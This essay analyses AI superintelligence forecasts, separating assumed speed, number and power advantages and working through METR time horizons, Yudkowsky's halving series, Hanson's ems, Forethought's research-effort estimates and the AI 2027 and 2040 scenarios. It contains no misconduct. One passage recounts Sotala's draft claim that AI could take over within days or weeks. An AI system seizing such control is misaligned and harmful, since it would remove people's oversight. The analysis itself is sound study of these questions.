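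If a model writes at a steady rate, converting tokens to clock time changes *a* but not *b*. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the fitted curve for GPT-5.4 implies about 2 minutes for a problem that takes people 6 minutes, 10 minutes for a one-hour problem and 24 minutes for a four-hour one. Its speed-up factor would rise from just under 3 to about 6 and then 10. These figures exclude time the model spends waiting for its programs to run.

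Interpreting Holmes and Schmitt's exponent in terms of speed and power superintelligence is an inference, since they don't write about either. On that reading, a *b* below 1 doesn't fit a pure speed advantage. The models seem to save a larger share of the work on harder puzzles, as one would expect from better methods.

*b* can also fall below 1 when a machine's underlying method is no better than a person's. Suppose a purely fast machine uses 1,000 tokens for every minute of human time, plus 10,000 tokens to check each answer. A 10-minute problem then takes 20,000 tokens and a 100-minute problem takes 110,000. Ten times the human time requires only 5.5 times the tokens, so *b* is about 0.74. Holmes and Schmitt mention such "overthinking" on easy problems as a possible cause, but they don't know how large the effect is.

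The models may instead save most of their time on the programming. In their example, a person thinks about the mathematics for 30 minutes and then programs for two hours, while a model spends 45 minutes on the mathematics and then programs for 15. The model finishes in an hour, compared with two and a half for the person, but it is slower at the mathematics, which is the part that needs insight. Clock times for each part of a solution would help settle this, but a record of tokens and answers doesn't include them.

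The fit also doesn't cover the puzzles that a model usually gets wrong, which matter most for power. Holmes and Schmitt found that success fell as human time rose, roughly as if a model had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each unit of work. On this pattern, GPT-5.4 would succeed about half the time on a problem that takes people four hours, a quarter of the time at eight hours, and about once in a thousand attempts at forty. If the pattern continued, the cost of a correct answer would eventually grow exponentially, and no *b* below 1 could offset that growth. However, only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than about four hours, so the forty-hour figure is weakly supported.

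### The time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress, METR's 50 percent time horizon, also uses human time. METR gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

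An agent's time horizon doesn't measure its speed, because the hours are how long a person takes to do the task. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in fifteen minutes or in three hours. The horizon also doesn't measure power alone. A task can take a long time because it is hard or because it has many steps, each of which is fairly easy. An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of fifty will do badly on tasks with many steps, even if it can do each step. And since a person can do all the tasks, the test can't detect an ability that people lack.

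Human time also predicts an agent's success only roughly. An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks get barely harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

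For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours from METR's data file (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, three months later, was about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A claim that a newer model has, for example, a 60-hour horizon on those tasks would be an extrapolation, because most of them are much shorter.

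The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. Holmes and Schmitt calculated the same kind of horizon for GPT-5.4 on Project Euler, using the same set of model answers each time. They got 2.7 hours using the single fastest solver of each problem, 4.3 hours using the five fastest and 107 hours using the fifty fastest. Some of the slower solvers may have started days after a problem came out, which would explain part of the difference.

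METR later added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that take people far longer, in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker at judgement than at programming. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Greater speed won't improve such work if longer thinking doesn't.

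### Copies, full marks and single domains

A system's total output can rise while each answer takes longer, but forecasters sometimes count extra copies as speed. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, from 140 to 438 tokens a second, but each reasoned answer came out at half its former speed, and the average wait rose from 39 to 87 seconds. The share of these answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 percent to 1.4 percent.

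Running copies in parallel saves clock time if attempts often fail and checking is quick. If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, one copy needs four attempts on average, one after another. Ten copies working at once have a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds in the first round, provided their failures are independent. But even a million copies can't produce the answer in less time than one successful attempt takes. METR makes a similar distinction in defining its tasks, and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

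A saturated test leads to a different error, because full marks set only a lower limit on a system's power. Two systems that both score 99 percent may differ widely on harder problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on it, but only 62.7 percent with the neutral software that the test's organisers use to compare models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The organisers said that even the higher score would not prove general intelligence, because closed and predictable puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

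Results from one domain may not carry over even to neighbouring work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, on research tasks at the company, agents working alone succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training, 35 percent at launching it and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's horizon greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, partly because test designers favour work that a computer can mark. METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A system with a 16-hour horizon in programming could have one of about ten minutes in a field where horizons are a hundred times shorter.

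## Choosing which advantage a forecast assumes

Tests of today's systems can't show how fast or how powerful a machine will be in ten years. Forecasters therefore have to make assumptions about speed, number and power, and these assumptions often determine the result. Many forecasts assume large gains in speed or number but barely address power.

### Why speed is easier to assume

A forecaster can convert a speed-up factor, such as "a hundred times human speed", into a century of thinking every year and use that figure in further calculations. The forecaster can't do anything similar with "a hundred times human power", because power has no measure.

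A speed premise also makes no claim about minds beyond ours. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divides the argument for superintelligence into three premises. The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow soon afterwards. The third is that this AI will soon lead to one at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

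Chalmers supports the claim about average human intelligence partly with brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves as the brain does would be AI. Someone who forecasts fast machines needs only this argument and faster hardware, while someone who forecasts powerful ones needs the whole argument, which also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers grants that a critic could deny this assumption.

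Bostrom's hardware ratio of ten million seems to offer a ready-made figure for speed. It compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 billion cycles a second. But a machine may need many more successive steps than a brain does for the same piece of thinking:

speed-up factor = (machine steps per second / brain steps per second) ÷ (machine steps needed / brain steps needed)

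Suppose a person recognises a face in half a second. In that time a neuron can fire at most 100 times, while a processor gets through a billion cycles, ten million times as many. Despite this hardware ratio, a program that needs a billion successive cycles to recognise the face is no faster than the person, while one that needs a thousand is a million times faster. At least for systems like today's, a better starting point than the hardware ratio is METR's finding that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

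A forecast might assume power as well as speed because power could remove obstacles that speed leaves in place. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for each furnace run, but one with a better theory might see that only 3 of the 500 planned runs are worth doing. A forecaster who relies on this has to name the obstacle and explain why a better mind could get round it, because otherwise assuming power can justify any result.

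There is also a historical reason not to base a forecast on speed alone. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* points out that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although the brain's "cycle speed" didn't change. Larger populations, better tools and accumulated knowledge are more likely causes. Faster thinking might still have a large effect, since nobody has tried it, but the historical record more directly supports a forecast based on the number of minds.

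### The halving series

A forecast can assume little about how intelligent AIs will be and still reach an extreme conclusion. According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a "speed explosion" in 1985, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a very short version of it in 1996. A later edition of Yudkowsky's essay, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), opens with the question of what happens if computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs do the research.

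Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling takes two years of work. When AIs first reach human level and take over the work, they need two years to double their own speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times faster than at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, about two minutes remain. An infinite number of doublings would fit into the four years, which is why Yudkowsky called the end point a singularity.

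Yudkowsky's forecast doesn't require the machines to become any cleverer. In a November 1996 message to the Extropians mailing list, quoted by Michael Lorrey (1996), he wrote, "You don't need enhanced smartness". He thought Moore's law applied to itself was enough. Moore's law is the observation that computers of a given price double in power at regular intervals. Lorrey put the interval at 18 months, which would shorten the whole series of doublings from four years to three.

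In the same exchange, the economist Robin Hanson objected that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years of thinking as the machine experiences them. The sum is finite because Yudkowsky assumes that every doubling takes the same number of subjective years. Moore's law describes doublings in calendar years, during which human engineers worked at a constant speed and each generation of chips may have been harder to design than the last.

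Suppose instead that each doubling takes *g* times as much thinking as the one before. The machines still become twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes *g*/2 times as long on the calendar. If *g* is below 2, the total is

2 / (1 − *g*/2) years

This gives Yudkowsky's four years if *g* = 1, eight years if *g* = 1.5, and forty if *g* = 1.9. If *g* is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years, as in ordinary Moore's law. If *g* is above 2, progress slows. Any fixed delay in each round, such as the time to build a factory, also rules out an infinite number of doublings in a finite time.

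*Sustained Strong Recursion* considers what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers on their desks. It concludes that the doubling time for chip power might only change from 18 months to 17 or 19, because the speed of those computers probably isn't what limits the engineers. This shows that faster computers need not have caused the past doublings, even though the two went together. It doesn't refute the halving series, which speeds up the engineers themselves and not just their tools.

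Eugene Leitl (1996), another member of the mailing list, doubted that the doublings would continue at all. He wrote that computing was already in "the saturation zone" and that processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. He was wrong about saturation, since computers kept improving for decades, but his point about memory is still useful to forecasters because a machine with a very fast processor may spend most of its time waiting for data.

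Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, but he also combines them in an example. Each machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. After ten generations, speed has risen 1,024-fold and intelligence about 2.6-fold, if intelligence can be meaningfully measured in percentages. The date in this forecast depends entirely on the gains in speed, because without them each generation would take two calendar years, unless greater intelligence also reduced the amount of work.

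Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop such a process eventually, but he thinks it could first take speed and intelligence far beyond the human level, since human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits. He doubts that hardware trends can be used to predict when AI will arrive, because he sees software as the bigger obstacle. Yudkowsky's early forecast of a singularity by 2021 supports that doubt. On his site, Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The series is still useful as an extreme case of what follows from speed alone if nothing limits it.

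### What greater power would buy

The effects of greater power are harder to calculate than those of greater speed, but research on human experts gives some idea of what it might achieve. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn from little data which actions will best serve one's goals. He says a mind far better than ours at this would most likely count as a quality superintelligence.

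Sotala argues that experts differ from novices mainly in their mental representations, the stored patterns they use to interpret a situation and predict what comes next. One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. If he had lacked a sense of how a kitchen fire should behave, thinking faster might not have saved the crew.

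In unfamiliar situations, experts also run small mental simulations of what might happen. Sotala's early draft (2016) cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people usually handle about three causes and six changes of state at a time. A professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He was fairly accurate, although unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close failing plants. Less sophisticated experts named two of the factors and ran no simulation.

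Klein suspects that working memory sets this limit. If so, a machine with a much larger working memory could build a model with thousands of interacting factors and correct it when it failed. It could also follow several lines of enquiry at once without losing track of the main question. Computer models already have thousands of variables, but Sotala thinks that combining many different kinds of knowledge in one simulation would take far more memory and computing than the models of his time used.

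To estimate the benefit, Sotala uses the "superforecasters", the best performers in a tournament where volunteers predicted political and economic events. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. The tournament measured error with the Brier score, and on the scale used here a perfect forecaster scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the others averaged 0.37.

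Sotala doubts that the superforecasters considered vastly more factors than other people, because some of them had many questions to answer and spent only a few hours a day on them. A fairly small improvement in method may therefore let a forecaster see much further ahead. But the evidence comes from differences between people, on questions that organisers chose because the answers would be known fairly soon, so it can't show that the same gains continue far above the human range.

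Greater ability seems to keep bringing benefits, at least within the human range. Sotala cites a long study of exceptionally able young people. Even within the top 1 percent of ability, the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter. About 3 percent of the top quarter got tenure at one of the fifty best American universities, compared with 0.4 percent of the bottom quarter.

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, objects that prediction has hard limits. Small errors grow as a forecaster looks further ahead, and beyond a certain point more computing hardly helps. For example, if the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days, and a million times more precisely by about forty. If wars and elections behave in the same way, a mind far more powerful than ours could predict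 them only a little further ahead than we can.

Sotala accepts that there are limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. The width of the birth canal restricts the size of the human brain, and the brain's demand for energy restricts how many cells it can have. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful exactly where these biological constraints take effect. Whether something is predictable also depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories.

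Sotala adds that a powerful mind wouldn't need a perfect plan. Experts at most games can't work out a winning strategy before the first move, but they beat novices by adapting better as the game goes on. This seems right, and it weakens Lawrence's objection considerably. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be, though, and some of that advantage comes from speed and number, since Sotala mentions reacting faster than human opponents and practising on many examples in parallel.

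He went further in his draft, calling it plausible that AI could take over within days or weeks. In the revised version, he drops that claim from the conclusion and says that the pace would depend on improvements in algorithms and hardware. Forecasters can apply his argument most safely one field at a time. Greater power should help most in fields with good feedback and regularities that people have missed, such as mathematics or software security. It should help much less in predicting the price of a single share ten years from now.

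### Fast copies of human minds

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a book-length forecast that assumes no increase in power. An "em" is a brain emulation running on a fast computer. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Ems are recognisably human, and Hanson expects them to displace people in most jobs once they become cheap, perhaps within a century.

According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson's baseline is an em economy that doubles at least once a month, while today's world economy doubles about every fifteen years. Doubling monthly for two years would make the em economy nearly 17 million times larger. Reason gives a range from thousands to perhaps billions of times.

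The speed of the ems would not be enough on its own to produce this growth. The economy now doubles every fifteen years, or 180 months, so doubling every month would require it to grow 180 times faster. That would happen automatically if people, factories, ships and mines all ran 180 times faster, much as in Hutter's example of a world that speeds up as a whole. In Hanson's world, however, the minds speed up and most of the physical equipment doesn't. The growth must therefore depend heavily on how easily ems can be copied, since copying lets the number of workers rise as fast as anyone can build computers for them, while a human workforce takes decades to double.

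*Reason* reports that the ems all descend from about a thousand scanned people, in "clans" with billions or even trillions of members. A million copies of one engineer can do a million engineers' work, but they all start with the same blind spots. The forecast is therefore more convincing about production than about discovery, where different kinds of minds may matter more.

Assuming human-level minds lets Hanson apply what social scientists know about people to a society of ems. The critique *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* argues that his analysis tacitly treats ems as "just as human as you or me", and that an agnostic author would have spent about half the book on biological humans. This criticism matters a great deal for judging whether an age of ems would be good and whose lives count, but less for forecasting output, which only requires ems to work as people do.

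### Counting AI researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, also assumes mainly an advantage in numbers, but in research. It measures the work of all AI systems by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to contribute as much, which gives forecasters a common unit for very different systems.

The paper then estimates how fast AI research effort would grow. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5). Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.

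AI's rapid growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI does only a tiny share of the work. That changes at parity, when AI contributes as much as all human researchers together. If each contributes one unit at parity and both trends continue, a year later AI contributes 25 units and people about 1.04. Total effort has then risen 13-fold, from 2 units to about 26. After another year it is about 626. The paper concludes from growth of this kind that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

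The conclusion depends most on the trends continuing up to parity and for some time beyond it. The paper expects some of them to slow down. It estimates that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop them, and that algorithms might become 1,000 times more efficient over the same period. Together, these gains would increase effective training computing ten-million-fold over a decade, or about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year recently. That would still be far faster than anything human research has achieved, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the current pace continuing. It also depends, separately, on extra research effort producing extra progress.

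The 25-fold figure counts only additional copies, not gains in power. The paper therefore treats it as an underestimate, since a company could use better training to run fewer but smarter models. In some fields, exceptional people are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, although human brains differ only modestly in size. The paper doesn't estimate how much smarter AI would add. Forecasters typically handle power this way, saying that its effect could be very large but that they have no good way to quantify it.

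Measuring AI labor in equivalent researchers also obscures the difference between speed and number. A thousand researchers' worth of AI could be a thousand copies working at human speed or ten copies working a hundred times faster, and only the fast copies would shorten a long chain of dependent steps. A forecaster who cares about problems with such chains needs to keep speed and number separate.

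*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a century of progress in ten years by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon less than four years later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed while technology developed faster, whereas if everything had sped up equally, history would have taken the same course in less time. The paper therefore compares the situation to one in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Whether the new technology came from a few fast machines or a great many slow ones, people would be equally short of time to make decisions.

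### Forecasts that combine the advantages

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes all three advantages in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields, works much faster than people and runs in a very large number of copies. He expects it to compress decades of progress in biology and medicine into a few years.

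Amodei lists factors that would hold back even very intelligent machines, including slow experiments, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He therefore doesn't simply multiply the rate of discovery by the speed of thought. His conclusion depends less on the machines' exact speed than on how far they could work around these limits over time, which is a judgement about power and the hardest part of the forecast to check.

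In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story instead of calculating a single result. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, discarding and rewriting the scenario many times. They admit that much of it is guesswork. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.

In the scenario's early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster with its system, Agent-1, than it could without AI. This is a research multiplier of 1.5, so improvements that would have taken eighteen months take twelve. Agent-1 isn't superintelligent. It knows more facts than any person and solves well-specified programming problems extremely quickly, but it is bad at even simple tasks that take a long time, such as finishing a video game it has never played. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare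 it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. The multiplier could come almost entirely from speed and breadth of knowledge, with people supplying the judgement.

A multiplier for algorithmic progress also overstates the effect on AI progress as a whole, because better hardware and larger budgets contribute too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth in training computing at 4.5-fold a year and the gain from better algorithms at threefold, for a combined 13.5-fold. If algorithmic progress ran 50 percent faster, algorithms would gain about 5.2-fold a year and the total would be about 23-fold. Overall progress would then be only about 21 percent faster, measured by the time it takes to reach a given level.

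Later in the scenario, the AI systems become more numerous, faster and more capable, and the multiplier rises. This resembles Yudkowsky's halving series, with research on better AI instead of faster chips. As in the series, much depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Because the three advantages grow together, a reader can't easily tell how much of the later acceleration would remain if the machines became faster and more numerous but never more powerful than the best people.

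A multiplier can also make a forecast look more precise than it is, because it shows how much faster a field advances but not why. Two forecasters might both assume a multiplier of 10 for AI research, one because she expects a huge number of competent programmers and the other because he expects a few brilliant theorists. They could still disagree sharply about medicine or physics, where programmers may be less useful.

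The same group, the AI Futures Project, took a different approach in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which describes its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. The premise therefore includes a political decision as well as assumptions about machines. In a comment on the announcement, one reader doubted that political leaders would accept the group's view of AI by 2028 and asked why no government in the scenario simply takes over the AI companies. Such doubts don't affect the group's estimate of how soon superintelligence would be technically possible.

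*AI 2040* also suggests that extreme growth could come before superintelligence. Another passage in the comments quotes a footnote from the scenario, in which the group's economic model has world output growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. That is about 70 percent a year. (The footnote's wording is "200x orders of magnitude", which must be a slip, since it also describes the average person as about 200 times richer.) This growth happens before the scenario's superintelligence exists and despite strict limits on AI and robot production. It presumably comes from large numbers of AI workers and robots, which would make it closer to Hanson's forecast than to one based on cognitive power.

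### The premises compared

The forecasts differ most in what they assume about power. None relies on power alone, and the two with the clearest calculations, the halving series and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, leave out gains in power.

| Forecast | Speed | Number | Power | Result | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's halving series | Doubles with every two subjective years of work | Not specified | Human level | Unlimited speed after four years | Each doubling takes the same amount of thinking |
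| Hanson | Faster than people | As many copies as the economy can support | Human level | An economy that doubles about once a month | Copying workers is cheap |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Optional extra, not in the main estimate | Grows about 25-fold a year | Human level in the main estimate; gains would add to it | A century of technological progress in under ten years | Growth continues past parity with human researchers |
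| Amodei | Much faster than people | Very many copies | Above leading experts in most fields | Decades of progress in biology in a few years | Machines can gradually work around the limiting factors |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Rises during the scenario | Rises during the scenario | Uneven at first, later superhuman | A research multiplier that starts at 1.5 and grows | Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next |

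## Working out the effect on research

After choosing a premise, a forecaster has to work out how much faster research would go. A machine that thinks 100 times faster than people will rarely make a field advance 100 times faster, because researchers also wait for experiments. A machine that chooses its experiments better can avoid some of this waiting, and extra copies of it can run some experiments in parallel.

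### A simple model of a project

The following model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real field. Suppose a project consists of a series of tests, and the researcher has to think before each one. The project then takes

time = (*n*/*q*) × (*c*/*s* + *e*)

where *n* is the number of tests a human researcher would need, *c* is the thinking time per test and *e* is the time a test takes to run. The speed-up factor *s* shortens only the thinking. The factor *q* stands for better choices, so a machine with *q* = 5 gets the same result from a fifth as many tests. For a human researcher, *s* and *q* are both 1.

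If a project has 100 tests, and each takes four days of thinking and one day to run, a person needs 100 × (4 + 1) = 500 days. A machine that thinks 100 times faster needs 104 days and spends nearly all of them waiting for tests to finish. A machine that thinks at human speed but chooses tests five times better needs only 20 tests, which take 100 days. On this project, a fivefold advantage in choosing therefore saves slightly more time than a hundredfold advantage in speed. A machine with both advantages needs 20.8 days. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer tests.

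| Days needed for the project | 15-minute tests | One-day tests | 30-day tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 401 | 500 | 3,400 |
| 100 times faster (*s* = 100) | 5 | 104 | 3,004 |
| Five times better choices (*q* = 5) | 80 | 100 | 680 |
| Both | 1 | 20.8 | 601 |

Faster thinking can speed up the research by a factor of at most (*c* + *e*)/*e*, which is 385 for the 15-minute tests, 5 for the one-day tests and about 1.13 for the 30-day tests. With 30-day tests, the fast machine is already so close to this limit that even infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve its result. Better choices give a fivefold gain in all three cases.

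A forecaster who assumes only speed should expect the largest effects in mathematics and some kinds of programming, and small effects wherever results take weeks. A forecast of rapid progress in medicine, such as Amodei's, requires assuming more than speed.

But speed can also lead to some of the better choices. With 30-day tests, the fast machine thinks for about an hour before each test and then waits a month. It could instead think for two days, which is equivalent to 200 days of thought for a person. If this halved the number of tests to 50, the project would take 50 × (2 + 30) = 1,600 days instead of 3,004. At some point, more thought of the same kind would stop helping, and only a more powerful mind could choose better tests.

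In the model, *q* can also grow without limit, which is unrealistic. Doctors have to try a new drug on patients no matter how well its designers chose it. If ten of the 30-day tests are unavoidable and have to be done one after another, no machine can finish in less than 300 days, which is about one eleventh of the time a person would take.

### Many copies or one fast mind

The formula describes a single researcher. When many work in parallel, some try the same things, and economists allow for this by raising total effort to a power below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls that power the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If it is one half, a thousand copies of a researcher do only about 32 times the work of one, because 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. One mind running 1,000 times faster avoids this loss, so matching it would take a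 million copies.

The square root is only an example, and the data Tadepalli uses can't separate this parameter from others in his model. Copies of an AI might duplicate less work than people do because they can share what they learn, or they might duplicate more because they have the same blind spots.

The duplication matters less when tests take longer. If the thousand copies speed up the thinking 32-fold, the project with 15-minute tests takes them 14 days, compared with 1.4 days for the single fast mind. With one-day tests, the copies take 113 days and the fast mind takes 100, because both spend most of the time waiting for tests.

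Copies do much better when they can run tests side by side. If none of the 30-day tests depends on another, 100 copies working at human speed with 100 sets of equipment can finish the project in 34 days, while the single machine with *s* = 100 and one set of equipment needs 3,004 days. If the tests come in ten rounds and each round depends on the one before, the copies need 340 days. In a field with slow tests, a forecast based on the number of copies can therefore predict faster progress than one based on speed, but only if it also explains how the copies would get the laboratories.

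Having more researchers may not make up for a lack of ability. In the standard economic model of research, only total effort matters, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Luuk's simulation of better choices

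The fivefold advantage in choosing was arbitrary. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated how much an agent could gain from choosing better hypotheses to test. Each agent faced 100 hypotheses that might improve its score, mixed in most scenarios with 300 or 900 that could not. It could test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and the value of each depended on which others it had already accepted.

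A single number, *β*, represented the agent's intelligence. The agent picked the available hypothesis that would most improve its score with probability *β*, and otherwise picked at random. Luuk gave a "regular" agent a *β* of 0.1, a superintelligent one 0.9 and a perfect chooser 1.

If a share *r* of the available hypotheses would improve the score, an agent picks one of them with probability *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When half of the hypotheses would improve the score, the superintelligent agent succeeds in 95 percent of its tests and the regular agent in 55 percent, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times faster. When one in a hundred would, they succeed in 90.1 and 10.9 percent of their tests, and the superintelligent agent is 8.3 times faster. As *r* approaches zero, this speed advantage approaches its upper limit of 9, the ratio of the two values of *β*.

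Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each, and the superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times sooner than the regular one. The gain was smallest when the agents already had most of the knowledge and faced no useless hypotheses, because even random choices then often succeeded. It was largest in a "physical" setting, where 90 percent of the hypotheses were useless and each test took 100 units of time. In a "digital" setting, where each test took one unit, the gain was 8.6-fold, but it fell to 2.8-fold when Luuk added compulsory approval delays.

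Even the perfect chooser needed 902 time units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk argues from this that being much better at choosing need not mean fast progress. The superintelligent agent took 979 units in the physical setting, more than ten times as long as the regular agent took in the digital one.

Much of this result follows from the simulation's design. The perfect chooser ran about nine tests in either setting, so the gap between 902 and 9.4 comes almost entirely from making each physical test 100 times longer. The ninefold ceiling also comes from setting *β* at 0.1 and 0.9. Against a "naive" agent with a *β* of 0.009, the superintelligent one was up to 55 times faster. Nobody has measured *β* for human scientists, so the simulation can't give a value of *q* for a real field.

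Thinking takes no time in the simulation, so a speed advantage could not have helped any of the agents. The agents also choose from a fixed list of hypotheses, whereas a powerful mind might contribute most by thinking of a new hypothesis or a quicker way to test the existing ones. The simulation is most useful for showing that some tests remain necessary however well an agent chooses.

### Simulations, cheaper tests and better experiments

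People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that machines would find ways around slow tests. In forecasts like Forethought's, research effort grows many times over each year, so plenty would be available to look for these workarounds.

One way to save time is to replace physical tests with computer simulations. Suppose a simulation can settle 90 of the 100 thirty-day tests in a tenth of a day each. The fast machine then needs 313 days instead of 3,004, with 4 days for thinking, 9 for simulations and 300 for the remaining tests. The physical tests still take up nearly all the time. Researchers also have to compare the simulation with real results to know that it is reliable. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

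Researchers can also make each test quicker. Suppose they need ten 30-day tests to develop a method that cuts each of the project's 100 tests to three days. The fast machine then finishes in about 604 days, including the development. Luuk objects that researchers have to check any new method against reality at the old pace. The first 300 days in this example account for those checks, and the later tests still save time. Luuk grants that better instruments could make subsequent tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

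A better experiment can also answer more than one question. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A researcher can instead mix half of the samples together and test the mixture to learn which half contains the contaminated one. Repeatedly halving the remaining samples this way finds it in ten tests. For a million samples, testing one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average, and halving takes about 20. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would save only a constant factor, and that his ceiling already covers it. In this example the saving grows with the number of samples, so his argument doesn't hold in general.

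These methods don't work everywhere. A trial of whether a drug prevents a disease over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers can find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Some of the methods also don't require power superintelligence. People invented simulation and the mixing of samples, so fast machines of human ability could presumably invent more such methods. Assuming power superintelligence adds the possibility of shortcuts that people would never find, but a forecaster who relies on these shortcuts should be able to say which tests they might replace.

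### Ideas that get harder to find

The calculation so far has kept *n* the same, which assumes that each discovery is no harder than the last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder because researchers make the easy ones first. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling rose about 18-fold.

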